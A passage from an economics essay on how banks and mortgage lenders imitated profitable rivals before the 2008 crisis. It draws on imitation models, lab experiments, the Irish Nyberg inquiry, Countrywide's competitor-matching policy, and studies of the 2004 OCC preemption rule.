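Suppose p is 0.6, so a bad project succeeds 40 percent of the time, and successes are twice as visible as failures. Successes then make up 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57 percent, of the results firms see. This is close to the 60 percent they would expect from a good project if every result were visible. If a success earns 1, a failure loses 1, and firms begin 60 percent confident that the project is good, there is a 25 percent chance that every firm adopts the bad project and none ever stops. If all results were visible, firms would eventually abandon it.

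Hirshleifer and Plotkin expected the effect to be weaker for large firms, whose failures make the news. It could still apply to big banks and lenders, because failures are also invisible when they have not happened yet. Many subprime loans were in this position while house prices were rising, and a rival that counted only the losses so far would make much the same mistake. Unlike failures that stay hidden, late losses eventually appear, many of them at once, so a boom that depends on overlooking them cannot last forever.

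Hirshleifer and Plotkin also used the Price equation. As long as every earlier firm has adopted the project, selection has no variety to act on, so any change must come from later firms drawing their own conclusions. This result is unusual because evolutionary models typically treat copying as a form of selection, in which successful strategies leave more copies. The firms in this model reason about what they see, and may reject a project that all their predecessors adopted. Both processes would count as changed conduct in the accounting by firm at the start of this section.

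### Experiments on copying the successful

Offerman and Schotter (2009), in *Imitation and luck*, tested whether people copy the lucky when they have the chance to learn something better. In two experiments, subjects made a risky decision whose result depended partly on luck. Some could first see what earlier participants had done in the same task. Offerman and Schotter ranked these earlier participants by their success, according to the 2007 working paper of the same title.

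In the first experiment, subjects made a decision about production and chose which earlier participants to look at. They could have chosen participants who would help them work out the best answer, but most looked at lucky risk-takers and imitated them.

The second used a takeover game, in which a buyer bids for a company without knowing its value. The seller knows the value and accepts any bid at least that high. In a common version, the company's value to the seller is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the company is worth 50 percent more to the buyer. If the seller accepts a bid of 60, the company is worth between 0 and 60 to the seller, or 30 on average. That makes it worth 45 on average to the buyer, who loses 15 on average. Any positive bid loses money on average, but a few high bidders get a valuable company and come out ahead.

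Offerman and Schotter used two versions of the game, one where people tend to bid too much (the "winner's curse") and one where they tend to bid too little. Subjects imitated successful players in both, which made their decisions worse in the first version and better in the second, where taking more risk was the right choice. In all the tasks, people who could look at others appeared more willing to take risks than people who could not, so imitation pushed people towards risk whether or not it was worth taking.

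Subjects in these experiments may have copied others partly because the problem was difficult. Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Copy Trading*, told their subjects how the investments worked and let them simulate the results as often as they liked. The 176 subjects, students in Heidelberg, chose among a safe asset and three risky ones. The riskiest had a 4 percent chance of crashing in each of 40 periods, so someone who held it to the end had about an 80 percent chance of a crash.

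Everyone chose an asset once without seeing anyone else's results. Before the second choice, one group saw a ranking of the profits that 80 other students had made and the assets they had picked. Another group saw the same ranking and could also press a button to copy someone's next decision. In the second choice, 48 percent of those who saw only the ranking chose the riskiest asset, compared with 32 percent of those who saw no ranking. In the group with the button, 65 percent chose the riskiest asset or copied someone who had held it. Of the 48 people in that group, 17 copied someone, and 12 of those 17 copied the top earner.

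More cautious people, as measured by an earlier choice between lotteries, were more likely to copy the top earner. This is a little surprising, but they may have seen a proven winner as the safe option. The copiers did well because the top earner happened to switch to a less risky asset and made a good profit, so their success isn't evidence that they chose wisely.

People also copy a successful person more than an unsuccessful one, even when both behaved the same way. Van Tilburg and Mahadevan (2019), in *When Imitating Successful Others Fails*, asked 96 Americans to choose six times between a certain $1.10 and a 50 percent chance of $2, which is worth only $1 on average. Each person first saw the choices of a supposed earlier participant. Those who saw someone make $11.10 from five risky choices and one safe one went on to make 2.56 risky choices on average, compared with 1.33 for those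 who saw someone make $1.10 from the same mix of choices.

In a second experiment, some people could choose whose choices to see. A third picked the most successful participant, 56 percent picked an average one, and 11 percent picked the least successful. Those who looked at the most successful participant made 3.22 risky choices on average, compared with 1.89 among people who saw nobody's choices, but they may already have been more inclined to take risks. A fairer comparison includes everyone who could choose whom to look at. Their average, calculated from the group averages, was about 2.4 risky choices, a modest increase over 1.89 that could be due to chance.

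Seeing other people's results does not always increase risk-taking. Apesteguia and colleagues discuss an experiment by Baghestanian, Gortner and van der Weele in which traders who could observe others held less risky portfolios. They suggest that the traders may have been more cautious because they also saw what would have happened under other outcomes. If so, showing would-be imitators what a strategy would have lost in a bad year, along with what it earned, would help limit risky copying.

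The experiments establish that people copy lucky risk-takers even when they have the information to do better, but they cannot show how many lenders did so. The participants were students and online volunteers playing for small sums, whereas bank executives have advisers, records going back decades and careers at stake.

### When competition removes bad strategies

An older argument in economics supports the opposite conclusion. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that competition selects profitable firms, even if their managers don't know what they are doing. Firms that happen to use profitable methods survive and the others disappear, so the industry eventually looks as though its managers had planned well. Milton Friedman made a similar argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits. He argued that a firm that does so, by whatever means, has money to expand, while one that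 doesn't will sooner or later lose the resources it needs.

Alchian allowed that in a very uncertain world, profits might go to the adventurous and lucky rather than the most careful, and that firms would imitate whoever had succeeded. His disagreement with the models above is therefore mainly about how quickly competition corrects mistakes and how much damage those mistakes do first.

In the two-bank industry, the Alchian and Friedman argument is right in the long run. A bad year is certain to come eventually, after an average wait of ten years, and it removes every risky bank. With growth alone, the risky banks need about 13 good years in a row to reach half of the industry's capital, and the chance of that is only 25 percent. If a fifth of careful banks also switch to the risky strategy each year, the risky banks have a majority after three good years, which have a 73 percent chance. So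 competition is much better at containing a risky strategy when firms do not copy each other, or when losses come soon after the risk.

The crash also has to remove the risky strategy permanently. The strategy starts spreading again if new owners start risky banks after the crash, or if the surviving banks have forgotten the crash ten years later. It also survives if a government rescues the banks that use it. If firms fail at different times, their rivals can learn from each failure while there are still careful firms around, but they can't if one bad year hits them all.

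Even perfect long-run selection would not necessarily favour safe banks. If banks retain their profits, the strategy with the highest compound growth over good and bad years wins. The careful bank grows by about 7 percent a year over the long run. A bank with the same loans but a leverage of 25 also survives a bad year, and it grows by more than 14 percent a year. It would eventually dominate the industry, as long as its creditors did not withdraw their money in a bad year.

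Stronger competition doesn't guarantee better survivors either. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, models a firm's performance as its skill plus random noise. In this model, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall, even though skill is unrelated to risk-taking and losses aren't delayed.

Copying successful competitors can still be worthwhile when good results mostly reflect good methods. In *Don't follow the leader*, Livan (2019) simulated people who tried to climb a ranking either by imitating the top performers or by trying things at random. Imitation raised overall welfare, but it also made people more alike and locked in the advantage of a few early winners, who were lucky and not necessarily talented. A bank that copies a rival's better method of checking borrowers' incomes is likely to benefit, as are its customers, but copying the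 rival's leverage or its willingness to skip the checks will raise profits just as visibly for a few years.

The specialist subprime lenders eventually failed, which fits Alchian and Friedman's argument, but by then looser terms had become common across the subprime market.

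## How lenders copied their fastest-growing rivals in Ireland and the United States

After Ireland's banks collapsed, two official investigations read the banks' internal papers and questioned the people who had been in charge. That is a better way to learn why a particular lender loosened its terms than studying figures for a whole market, which seldom show the reason.

In September 2010 the Irish government appointed Peter Nyberg, a retired official from the Finnish finance ministry, to find out within six months why so many banks had got into trouble at the same time. His staff drew on about 200,000 documents and held about 140 interviews, many with past and present leaders of the banks and the public authorities. The resulting report, *Misjudging Risk* (Commission of Investigation into the Banking Sector in Ireland, 2011), is usually known as the Nyberg report and covers six banks from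 2003 to January 2009.

Nyberg named no individuals. He later told a parliamentary inquiry that people had cooperated more readily because their reputations were not at stake (Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis, *Previous Reports on Ireland's Banking Crisis*, 2014). But the interviews all took place after the crash, when bankers had good reason to say that everyone else was doing the same thing and that objecting would have been useless. Readers cannot tell whether the evidence about competitive pressure came from the people with the most to excuse. The inquiry later questioned many bankers in public and by name, and the Joint Committee's *The Banks* provides a check on some of Nyberg's conclusions.

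### Anglo Irish Bank as the example to follow

Anglo Irish Bank lent almost entirely on commercial property and did not offer home loans. It had few branches and its business loans were not especially cheap, but it attracted developers by giving quick answers to known customers who needed large sums to close deals. Nyberg's commission found that when an application had problems, the attitude inside the bank was that "there is a 'yes' in there somewhere".

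Anglo's annual profit after tax rose from about €109 million in 2000 to about €1 billion in 2007. Its stock-market value rose from €0.6 billion in 2000 to a peak of €13.3 billion in mid-2007. Lending sped up after the bank changed chief executives in 2005. Between September 2004 and September 2008, its loans tripled from €23.7 billion to €72.2 billion. For most of the period, investors paid more for each euro of Anglo's earnings than for each euro earned by the other listed Irish banks.

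Investors, consultants, stock analysts, rating agencies and journalists all held Anglo up as a model, in Ireland and abroad. As late as 2007, a well-regarded consulting firm told a seminar at Allied Irish Banks, one of the country's two big full-service banks, that the bank should aspire to follow Anglo's example. Fintan Drury, a former Anglo director, told the joint committee that nobody questioned Anglo's property lending while it was earning exceptional returns.

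Nyberg thought that even general public information should have shown observers how heavily Anglo depended on property. However, they could not easily see the state of the individual loans. By May 2008, 20 customers owed about half of the bank's €41.7 billion Irish loan book. Many had given personal guarantees, but the wealth behind a guarantee was often property that the customer had already pledged to Anglo for another loan. A fall in property prices would therefore reduce the value of both the collateral and the guarantee.

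Accounting rules also made Anglo's example more attractive, because the profits its rivals were trying to match existed partly because losses had not yet been recorded. From 2005 the Irish banks had to follow international rules that, much like the American ones, delayed the recording of loan losses. In 2000 the six banks had reserves worth 1.2 percent of their loans. At that rate they would have had reserves of about €5.3 billion at the end of 2007, but they had €1.8 billion.

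Irish Nationwide Building Society, a much smaller lender, also served as a model. It had started out in home loans, but by 2007 construction and property made up 60 percent of its lending. It often lent developers the whole price of a building site, added the interest to the debt, and took 25 to 50 percent of their profit. Irish Nationwide expected another bank to refinance the loan once the developer had planning permission, so its strategy worked only if other banks were willing to lend to the same developers.

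Irish Nationwide's running costs were 10 percent of its income in 2007, compared with 56 percent at EBS, another building society. Irish Nationwide kept its costs low partly by doing without staff and systems that banks normally use to control risk. Rating agencies and other outsiders do not seem to have taken this as a warning.

### How the other Irish banks responded

The remaining four banks faced pressure from two competitors. Bank of Scotland entered the Irish mortgage market in 1999 with much lower interest rates, and profit margins on home loans fell. Meanwhile, Anglo was reporting profits that an ordinary mortgage lender could not match. According to Nyberg's commission, managers and directors at some of the banks feared that if they did not keep up, they would lose long-standing customers, their bank would lose value, and another bank would take it over. They also feared losing the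 respect of their profession.

Fear of a takeover helps explain why a rival's share price could influence lending. A bank whose shares lag is cheap to buy, and a bidder with highly valued shares can pay with them. Directors who wanted to keep their bank independent therefore needed its earnings to grow about as fast as its rivals'. Property was the only part of the Irish market large enough to supply that growth.

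Allied Irish Banks (AIB) moved early into commercial property lending. Nyberg found that AIB and several foreign-owned banks increased this lending to raise earnings and protect market share. The AIB board had a policy on how much the bank could lend to one borrower, and managers could approve exceptions of up to €250 million. In 2006 the board raised that limit to €750 million, reasoning that customers needed larger loans in a growing economy. By September 2008 AIB had €50.4 billion of construction and property loans, including €23.7 billion for development.

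Internal targets added to the pressure. AIB's Irish retail division did much of the bank's property lending, although AIB had corporate specialists who were better equipped to supervise large loans. The retail division kept the loans because handing them over would have reduced its profit. Pay seems to have mattered less at the top. AIB had one of the largest property exposures of the six banks, yet its chief executive earned the least relative to the bank's size. Several bankers told Nyberg that professional pride and natural competitiveness would have driven them just as hard for less money, though their high pay may have influenced that answer.

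AIB's former leaders gave the joint committee mixed evidence about which rivals the bank followed. Jim O'Leary, a former non-executive director, said the bank had felt it had to relax its mortgage standards, especially its loan-to-value limits, because competitors were so aggressive. Eugene Sheehy, its former chief executive, was asked to compare AIB's property lending with Anglo's and Bank of Ireland's, but would discuss only Bank of Ireland, which he considered the one comparable business. AIB seems to have copied its rivals' mortgage terms. In commercial property, it may have pursued the same growth as Anglo without copying Anglo's methods.

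Bank of Ireland followed AIB into commercial property soon afterwards. Nyberg found that both banks saw Anglo as a major threat. Bank of Ireland regarded AIB as its most significant competitor. Its 2005 analysis of competitors did not mention Anglo, but that analysis covered retail banking, in which Anglo had little part. Richie Boucher, who was Bank of Ireland's chief executive when he gave evidence, said the bank did compete with Anglo for the largest corporate property customers.

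Bank of Ireland was also more cautious than AIB. In September 2008 it had €38 billion of construction and property loans, including €13.1 billion for development. Yet in August 2008, with house prices already falling, its credit department advised in a memo that the bank might need to change its mortgage policy to protect its market share. The department also warned that the proposed change could leave the bank with too many loans to first-time buyers who had small deposits and large debts relative to income. Bank of Ireland was probably responding to its rivals at least as much as to market conditions, since those conditions by then favoured stricter terms.

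EBS was a building society owned by its members, so it had no share price to defend. In 2005, with competition squeezing its mortgage business, it decided to lend more to property developers to make up for the lost income. Its rivals had made this lending look profitable, but EBS had reason to look for new income even without their example. The board set strict caps on development lending, but the society had too few people who knew how to do it. Fergus Murphy, who became chief executive in 2008, told the joint committee that EBS was driven "more by survival than market share." He thought its development lending had helped to end its independence.

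Irish Life and Permanent stayed out of speculative property. Home loans made up 84 percent of its lending at the end of 2008, and Nyberg judged that its risk controls worked very well. Its risk lay in how it funded its loans. Between 2001 and 2007 its loans grew from €12.9 billion to €39.2 billion, while customer deposits grew only from €9.5 billion to €13.6 billion, and wholesale funding covered much of the difference. David Went, its former chief executive, said that its contingency plans relied on the authorities to provide support in a crisis. All the Irish banks had come to rely more on wholesale funding, and they took comfort from seeing their peers do the same. The euro had made this money cheap for everyone, so Irish Life and Permanent need not have been imitating any particular bank.

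The clearest case of copying involved mortgages for 100 percent of the price of a home. Ulster Bank, which belonged to the Royal Bank of Scotland, began offering them widely in 2005 through its subsidiary First Active. In July of that year, Went told the Irish regulator he had reservations about the product, but his bank concluded that it had to offer it too. Brian Goggin, then head of Bank of Ireland, described his bank as a "reluctant follower". Bank of Ireland offered the loans first to professionals and then to first-time buyers in general.

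Even Ulster Bank claimed to have been following others. Its former chief executive, Cormac McCarthy, told the joint committee that it had been losing first-time buyers to rivals that already made such loans. Perhaps some were doing so case by case before anyone advertised the product. Either way, the banks that adopted it did not wait to learn whether it was profitable. They copied it to avoid losing customers, whereas people in most of the models and experiments described earlier copy a strategy because it has earned high returns. Copying to keep customers can happen much faster because nobody has to wait for results.

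### Exceptions that became the rule

Nyberg's commission found that most of the Irish boards set targets for growth or profit and left their staff to meet them. Few boards decided on a general lowering of standards. Ireland did not have enough good borrowers for all the credit that six growing banks wanted to provide, so staff could meet their targets only by finding customers abroad or accepting weaker loans at home, and they did both.

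The banks' written policies changed more slowly than their lending. Loan officers asked for exceptions to the policy, and managers approved them. As exceptions became common, they attracted less attention. Some boards then rewrote the policy to cover the loans their banks were already making, and staff began asking for exceptions to the new policy. Banks also replaced strict managers with more sales-minded ones, which probably contributed.

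According to figures the joint committee obtained, exceptions at Ulster Bank peaked at 40 percent of mortgage approvals in July 2006. At Anglo, they made up 26 to 28 percent of loans approved each month in early 2008 and reached 42 percent that July. At AIB, exceptions to mortgage policy fell from 30 percent in 2004 to 21 percent in 2007. AIB may have become more careful, but the rate would also have fallen if the bank had loosened its policy so that more loans complied.

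This resembles the simulation by Viegas and colleagues, in which banks adopted the profit target of their most profitable rival. An Irish bank could become more like Anglo without studying how Anglo worked, because a similar growth target in the same small property market would lead its staff to make similar loans, sometimes to the same developers.

As the banks that were following Anglo moved into commercial property, Anglo's profit margins fell and it took greater risks to keep its customers, relaxing important parts of its credit policy in 2005, 2006 and 2007. Tom Browne, who ran its Irish lending, said that Anglo's managers could see from early 2006 that the market was overheating. The board decided to restrain development lending that year, but the bank kept lending to its existing customers. Browne called the failure to enforce the decision "a serious mistake".

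### The growth of speculative lending, and who lost most

Between 2002 and 2007, the six banks' property lending to Irish residents rose from €46 billion to €168 billion. The fastest growth was in the riskiest part, speculative loans for construction and property projects with no building or rental contract in place. These loans grew by an average of 56.5 percent a year, from about €4 billion to €35 billion, and their share of the banks' property lending rose from 8 to 21 percent. Home loans also more than doubled, but their share fell from 75 to 54 percent.

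After the crash, the Irish state created the National Asset Management Agency to take over the banks' large property loans. It paid much less than borrowers owed, and the discount is a rough measure of how bad the loans were. The last column of the table shows each bank's loss on these transfers as a share of its total customer loans in 2008.

| Bank | Customer loans, 2008 (€bn) | Loans transferred by end of 2010 (€bn) | Discount | Loss (€bn) | Loss as share of 2008 loans |
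|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish Nationwide | 10 | 8.5 | 64% | 5.5 | 55% |
| Anglo Irish Bank | 72 | 34.0 | 62% | 21.1 | 29% |
| AIB | 129 | 19.6 | 54% | 10.7 | 8% |
| Bank of Ireland | 136 | 9.3 | 42% | 3.9 | 3% |
| EBS | 17 | 0.8 | 60% | 0.5 | 3% |
| Irish Life and Permanent | 40 | None | – | – | – |

Nyberg concluded that each bank's losses reflected how prudent it had been, and the table broadly supports him. EBS's development loans were nearly as bad as Anglo's, but its caps kept the damage to about 3 percent of its loans. The two banks that other lenders most admired lost by far the most relative to their size.

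The table leaves out losses on the loans that the banks kept, and it does not measure funding risk. Irish Life and Permanent transferred no loans, yet it ran into severe trouble when the wholesale markets closed. The six banks together reported losses of €29.7 billion for 2009 and the first half of 2010, more than their combined after-tax profits of €21.1 billion from 2003 to 2008.

### Copying, displacement and common causes in Ireland

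Nyberg remarked that because property values were rising and credit was plentiful, all the banks could increase their property lending and reported profits at the same time without taking much market share from each other. If that is right, risk spread because conservative banks became less conservative, not because they shrank.

Michael Walsh, the former chairman of Irish Nationwide, told the joint committee that Anglo gained market share overall while AIB and Bank of Ireland lost it. The committee's figures for seven lenders, including Ulster Bank, support this. Anglo's share of their combined customer loans rose from about 7 percent in 2000 to 16 percent in 2008, while AIB's fell from 39 to 29 percent and Bank of Ireland's from 38 to 31 percent. Both big banks still roughly tripled their lending over that period.

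Property's share of all lending to Irish businesses and households rose from under 45 percent in 2002 to over 60 percent in 2008. A rough calculation suggests that most of this rise came from banks changing their mix of loans rather than from Anglo's growth. If Anglo had lent only on property and no other bank had changed its mix, Anglo's gain of nine or ten percentage points in market share would have raised property's share by only five or six points. The result is only indicative, because the market-share figures include foreign loans and start two years earlier.

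All the Irish banks had good reason to lend more on property even if they had ignored each other, so their changed conduct isn't necessarily evidence of copying. Joining the euro had lowered interest rates and opened up the European funding markets. The six banks' lending to Irish residents exceeded their deposits by €26 billion in 2002 and by €129 billion in 2008, and they filled the gap mostly with foreign money. Nyberg also described a national "speculative mania" among households, politicians, the press and bankers. He told the parliamentary inquiry that the crisis closely resembled earlier ones elsewhere, including the Finnish crisis he had worked on in the 1990s. Those countries had property crashes without Anglo Irish Bank, so Ireland might have had one without it too.

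Alternatively, banks may have taken similar risks on purpose, because a government is less likely to let them fail if they all get into trouble together. Nyberg notes that economists often cite this motive. It does not fit his evidence very well, since most of the people he interviewed said they had expected a mild slowdown at worst, and many had lost their own money.

Common conditions explain why all the banks were able to grow, but not why a chief executive would warn the regulator about 100 percent mortgages and then offer them himself. Copying explains those mortgages better. Both causes contributed to the boom in commercial property lending, because cheap credit made the loans possible and Anglo's results made it hard for a board to justify holding back. We cannot know from a single country how much smaller the boom would have been without Anglo.

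### Countrywide's promise to match any competitor

Countrywide Financial was the largest mortgage lender in the United States by the mid-2000s. It presented itself as a careful lender whose borrowers mostly had good credit. In June 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged its former chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, and two other executives, David Sambol and Eric Sieracki, with securities fraud. The SEC alleged that they had hidden from investors how risky the company's loans had become.

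Khuzami (2009), the SEC's director of enforcement, said in *Statement at News Conference Announcing Fraud Charges Against Former Countrywide Executives* that Countrywide had a "supermarket" or "matching" strategy of matching any loan a competitor offered. It would do this even if the competitor dealt mainly in subprime mortgages or the loan fell outside Countrywide's own written guidelines. According to Time's (2009) summary of the SEC's account, Countrywide wanted to protect its market share.

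According to the SEC, John McMurray, the chief risk officer, warned that this policy would make the company's standards a "composite of the riskiest products being offered by all of their competitors combined". Such a composite can be riskier than any of the products it is made from, as an invented example shows.

| | Highest loan-to-value ratio | Proof of income | Lowest credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
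| Lender A | 100% | Required | 700 |
| Lender B | 80% | Not required | 700 |
| Lender C | 80% | Required | 560 |
| Lender that matches the loosest limit in each column | 100% | Not required | 560 |

Lenders A, B and C each take one risk and protect themselves against the other two. Lender A, for example, asks for no deposit but checks that its borrowers have a good income and credit record. The lender in the last row would accept a borrower with no deposit, no proof of income and a poor credit record, whom all three rivals would turn away. A lender could avoid this by copying each rival's loan as a whole and offering the three loans separately. The SEC alleged that Countrywide combined such risks, including low credit scores, reduced paperwork and second mortgages that let people buy with no money down.

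Matching also loosens terms without tightening them again. If a rival loosens its terms, the matching lender does the same, but if the rival later tightens them, the lender may still have another competitor's loose terms to match. When two large lenders both have this policy, an exception that one makes for a favoured customer can become the other's standard offer without either lender judging whether the loan is profitable.

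According to the SEC's case summary, *Angelo Mozilo, David Sambol, and Eric Sieracki*, Countrywide's guidelines were as wide as they had ever been by the end of 2006, and it was making a growing number of exception loans, which fell outside even those guidelines. The SEC alleged that it did so even though exception loans defaulted more often. As at the Irish banks, loosening the policy did not end exceptions, because they were then made for borrowers who were too risky even for the new limits.

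The SEC relied heavily on Countrywide's internal messages. The International Business Times' *Countrywide exec warned about mortgage risks* reports that the SEC's complaint mentions McMurray 31 times. McMurray had asked the company to tell investors about its looser guidelines, and the SEC alleged that Sambol and Sieracki refused. Mozilo wrote that Countrywide was "flying blind" on mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed, and he urged the company to sell all the ones it held. He described another product, a pair of loans that together covered the full price of a home, as "toxic". Meanwhile, he made nearly $140 million by exercising stock options and selling the shares.

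These were a prosecutor's allegations, and no court ruled on them. The case was settled in October 2010, a few days before trial. Mozilo agreed to pay a $22.5 million penalty and give up another $45 million, part of which Countrywide covered, and he accepted a lifetime ban on running a public company. Sambol and Sieracki settled for smaller amounts. None of the three admitted or denied the charges.

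The case was also about what the executives told investors, and matching a competitor's loans was legal. According to the complaint, as recounted in SEC Actions' *The Countrywide Settlement*, an internal committee that included the three defendants reviewed the company's worsening condition, yet Mozilo and Sieracki signed official certifications of its accounts. The SEC had to prove deception, so it had good reason to pick out the most alarming messages. It had less need to exaggerate the matching policy, so that part of its account is more believable.

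If the SEC described its policy correctly, Countrywide copied its rivals more openly than any of the Irish banks did, matching their terms whatever the state of the market. But the policy could work only while investors were buying the loans, and all American lenders faced the same investor demand. Countrywide was also so large that it is hard to separate leaders from followers. Smaller lenders that lost customers to it had a reason to loosen their terms further, and Countrywide had committed itself to matching them again.

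### Washington Mutual and Fannie Mae

Washington Mutual, the largest US savings bank, took up riskier lending for reasons less tied to any particular rival. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the bank's internal papers for a 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. In January 2005 the bank's managers presented the board with what they called a higher-risk lending strategy, a shift from ordinary fixed-rate mortgages towards subprime loans, home-equity loans and mortgages with flexible payments.

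Higher-risk loans attracted the bank because investors paid more for them. According to its own figures for 2005, the bank gained 0.13 percent of a loan's value when it sold a fixed-rate mortgage and 1.5 percent when it sold a subprime one, or $260 compared with $3,000 on a $200,000 loan. Fixed-rate mortgages fell from 64 percent of the bank's new loans in 2003 to 25 percent in 2006, while higher-risk loans rose from 19 to 55 percent. Two months after the board saw the strategy, the chief executive, Kerry Killinger, told his chief risk officer in an email that he had never seen such a high-risk housing market.

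A price gap this large would have tempted Washington Mutual even if it had no rivals to copy. The refinancing wave had ended in 2003, and the bank's old business was shrinking. Its competitors' apparent success may have made the strategy easier to defend to the board, but Washington Mutual was mainly responding to the same conditions as other lenders.

Fannie Mae had to decide whether to follow its rivals, because it lost business whenever lenders made loans outside its guidelines and sold them to Wall Street instead. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, Thomas Lund, who ran Fannie Mae's single-family mortgage business, laid out the options for senior executives in June 2005. The company could "stay the course", keeping its standards and accepting a smaller market share, or "meet the market where the market is" and buy the riskier loans.

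The case for Fannie Mae keeping its existing standards depended on how long the new kinds of lending would last. If they were temporary, the company would lose some income for a few years and then get its customers back, but if they were permanent, its largest customers might learn to do without it. Lund's presentation recommended keeping the standards for the time being while building the ability to handle riskier loans. Over the next two years, the company bought many more mortgages with reduced proof of income or interest-only payments.

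Fannie Mae had another reason to move in this direction. The government set targets for the share of its business that had to serve people on low and moderate incomes, and raised them each year from 2005 to 2008. Both the targets and competition put real pressure on the company, though some of its critics put most of the blame on the targets. Many of the loans with reduced paperwork went to people who did not count towards the targets. The 2005 debate is also hard to understand without competition, because the executives themselves described their problem that year as a loss of business to competitors.

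Fannie Mae's delay proved costly because it held back while house prices were still rising, then bought more of the riskier loans in 2006 and 2007, when prices were peaking and starting to fall. Lenders that loosened their terms in 2002 had several years of rising prices to protect them, but many of the loans Fannie Mae bought late had almost no such protection.

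## Tests of whether competition lowered lending standards

Lenders in the same town tend to loosen their terms at about the same time. They might be copying each other or all responding to rising house prices, and their lending would look much the same either way. So economists have looked for events that put pressure on some lenders and not on others. Most American studies of such events find that competition lowered standards, especially for subprime borrowers. A comparison of states found the opposite, and economic theory allows for both results.

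### Two theories of competition and bank risk

A bank that expects to earn good profits for many years has a lot to lose by failing. Feng (2018), in *Bank Competition, Risk Taking, and their Consequences*, traces this argument to a 1990 paper by Michael Keeley, who called the value of those future profits the bank's charter value.

Suppose a bank earns $10 million a year and its owners value all its future profits at $100 million. Looser lending would add $5 million to this year's profit if the bank survives, but would create a 10 percent chance of failure. On average the owners would gain $4.5 million and lose $10 million, so they hold back. If new competitors cut the bank's profit to $3 million a year, its future profits are worth only about $30 million. The average loss is then $3 million, less than the $4.5 million gain, so the owners would benefit from looser lending.

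Keeley found that American banks took more risk in the 1980s, after deregulation exposed them to more competition. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz reached a similar conclusion in 2000 with a model in which competition reduces what a bank earns on safe assets, so the bank is willing to gamble for a smaller pay-off.

Boyd and De Nicolò argued in 2005 that theories in which competition makes banks take more risk leave out its effect on borrowers. A bank with little competition can charge more for its loans, and a business that pays a high interest rate has to take bigger risks to make a profit. Competition lowers the rate, which makes borrowers safer. Households are also more likely to fall behind on their payments when rates are higher. A 30-year mortgage of $200,000 costs $1,199 a month at 6 percent interest and $1,468 at 8 percent. However, a bank that charges less also collects less interest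 to cover defaults, so it is not necessarily safer.

Which argument applies depends on how lenders compete. Borrowers may well become safer if lenders cut interest rates, but Boyd and De Nicolò's argument is weak if lenders accept smaller deposits or stop checking incomes. Both can happen in the same market. In Ireland, Bank of Scotland's cheaper mortgages saved home buyers money but reduced the profits of other lenders, which turned to property development.

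In both theories, a bank responds to its own profits and need not imitate its rivals. It would do the same if it knew nothing about their lending terms.

### The rule that freed national banks from state laws

In 1994 Congress restricted abusive terms on very expensive mortgages, but it set the thresholds so high that the law covered only about 1 percent of subprime home loans. North Carolina passed a broader law in 1999, and by January 2007 twenty states and the District of Columbia had such laws. These laws required lenders to consider whether a borrower could repay, and they limited prepayment penalties, the fees for repaying a loan early.

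Prepayment penalties mattered a great deal to subprime lenders. They discouraged borrowers whose credit had improved from refinancing elsewhere at a lower rate, which would have left the lender with those whose credit had not. They also made it profitable to offer loans with low initial payments, because the lender could count on collecting the higher payments later.

On 7 January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, ruled that state laws on loan terms did not apply to national banks or their subsidiaries. State-chartered banks, credit unions and independent mortgage companies still had to obey those laws. The OCC prohibited national banks from engaging in unfair and deceptive practices, but most of the state officials contacted by the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, thought the rules had weakened their efforts to protect consumers.

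New Century, an independent lender, warned in its annual report for 2004 that competitors owned by national banks might be exempt from the state laws and take market share from it.

Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2019), in *Partial deregulation and competition*, used the rule as an experiment and found that national banks in states with predatory-lending laws began to make significantly more loans with prepayment penalties, relative to national banks in states without such laws. The detailed figures below come from their provisional draft, *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (2015). It covers nearly 7 million mortgages made between January 2002 and December 2005, from two years before the rule to two years after it.

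The simplest comparison in the draft is between national banks and other lenders in the same county and month, in states with the laws. This removes the effect of local house prices and local demand, but national banks might have changed for some unrelated reason. A stricter version subtracts the same difference in states without the laws, where the rule should have had no effect:

effect = (change at national banks − change at other lenders) in states with laws − (change at national banks − change at other lenders) in states without laws

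Suppose that in states with the laws, the share of loans with a prepayment penalty rises by 20 percentage points at national banks and 6 points at other lenders. In the remaining states, it rises by 8 points at national banks and 4 points at other lenders. The estimated effect is (20 − 6) − (8 − 4), or 10 percentage points.

In the simpler comparison, the rule raised the chance that a national bank's loan carried a prepayment penalty by about 14 percentage points. Around 30 percent of all loans in the sample had one. The credit scores of national banks' borrowers also fell by about 41 points relative to those of other lenders' borrowers. In the stricter comparison, this relative fall was only about 10 points, so most of the original 41 probably had little to do with the rule. The effect on prepayment penalties was also smaller, but it remained statistically significant.

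These effects were too small to explain much of the national boom. In the draft, Di Maggio and colleagues estimated that the direct effect on national banks accounted for about 10 percent of the growth in prepayment penalties and similar features.

### How lenders outside the rule responded

Many lenders that still had to obey the state laws loosened the terms that those laws did not restrict, rather than leaving the riskiest borrowers to the national banks and specialising in safer ones. They made more adjustable-rate loans, more loans with an initial interest-only period, and more loans that put off repayment of the principal in other ways.

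Lenders outside the rule responded most where they faced the most competition from national banks. Di Maggio and colleagues ranked counties by the share of 2003 lending that came from national banks. In the top two-thirds, lenders outside the rule increased their use of interest-only loans by about 5 percentage points and their use of the other two types by about 6 points each. In the bottom third, there was little sign of change.

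| | National banks | Other lenders in the same states |
|---|---|---|
| State limits on prepayment penalties after January 2004 | No longer applied | Still applied |
| Use of prepayment penalties | Rose | No significant change |
| Use of interest-only loans | Fell slightly | Rose where national banks were strong |
| Use of loans that deferred repayment of principal | Rose | Rose where national banks were strong |

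This pattern is hard to explain without competition, because a lender that simply wanted to take more risk had no reason to do so mainly in counties full of national banks. State law stopped the other lenders from copying the national banks' main change. According to the published article, they instead attracted the same borrowers with teaser rates, which are low interest rates that last only for an initial period. Countrywide's policy of matching competitors had a similar purpose, although it copied their terms directly.

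The timing also fits, since lenders not covered by the rule had followed similar paths in states with and without the laws before it, and a gap opened soon afterwards. In the draft, the complex mortgages these lenders made after the rule were about 5 percent more likely to default in counties where national banks were strong. The abstract of the published article does not mention this result, and its title no longer includes the phrase "race to the bottom".

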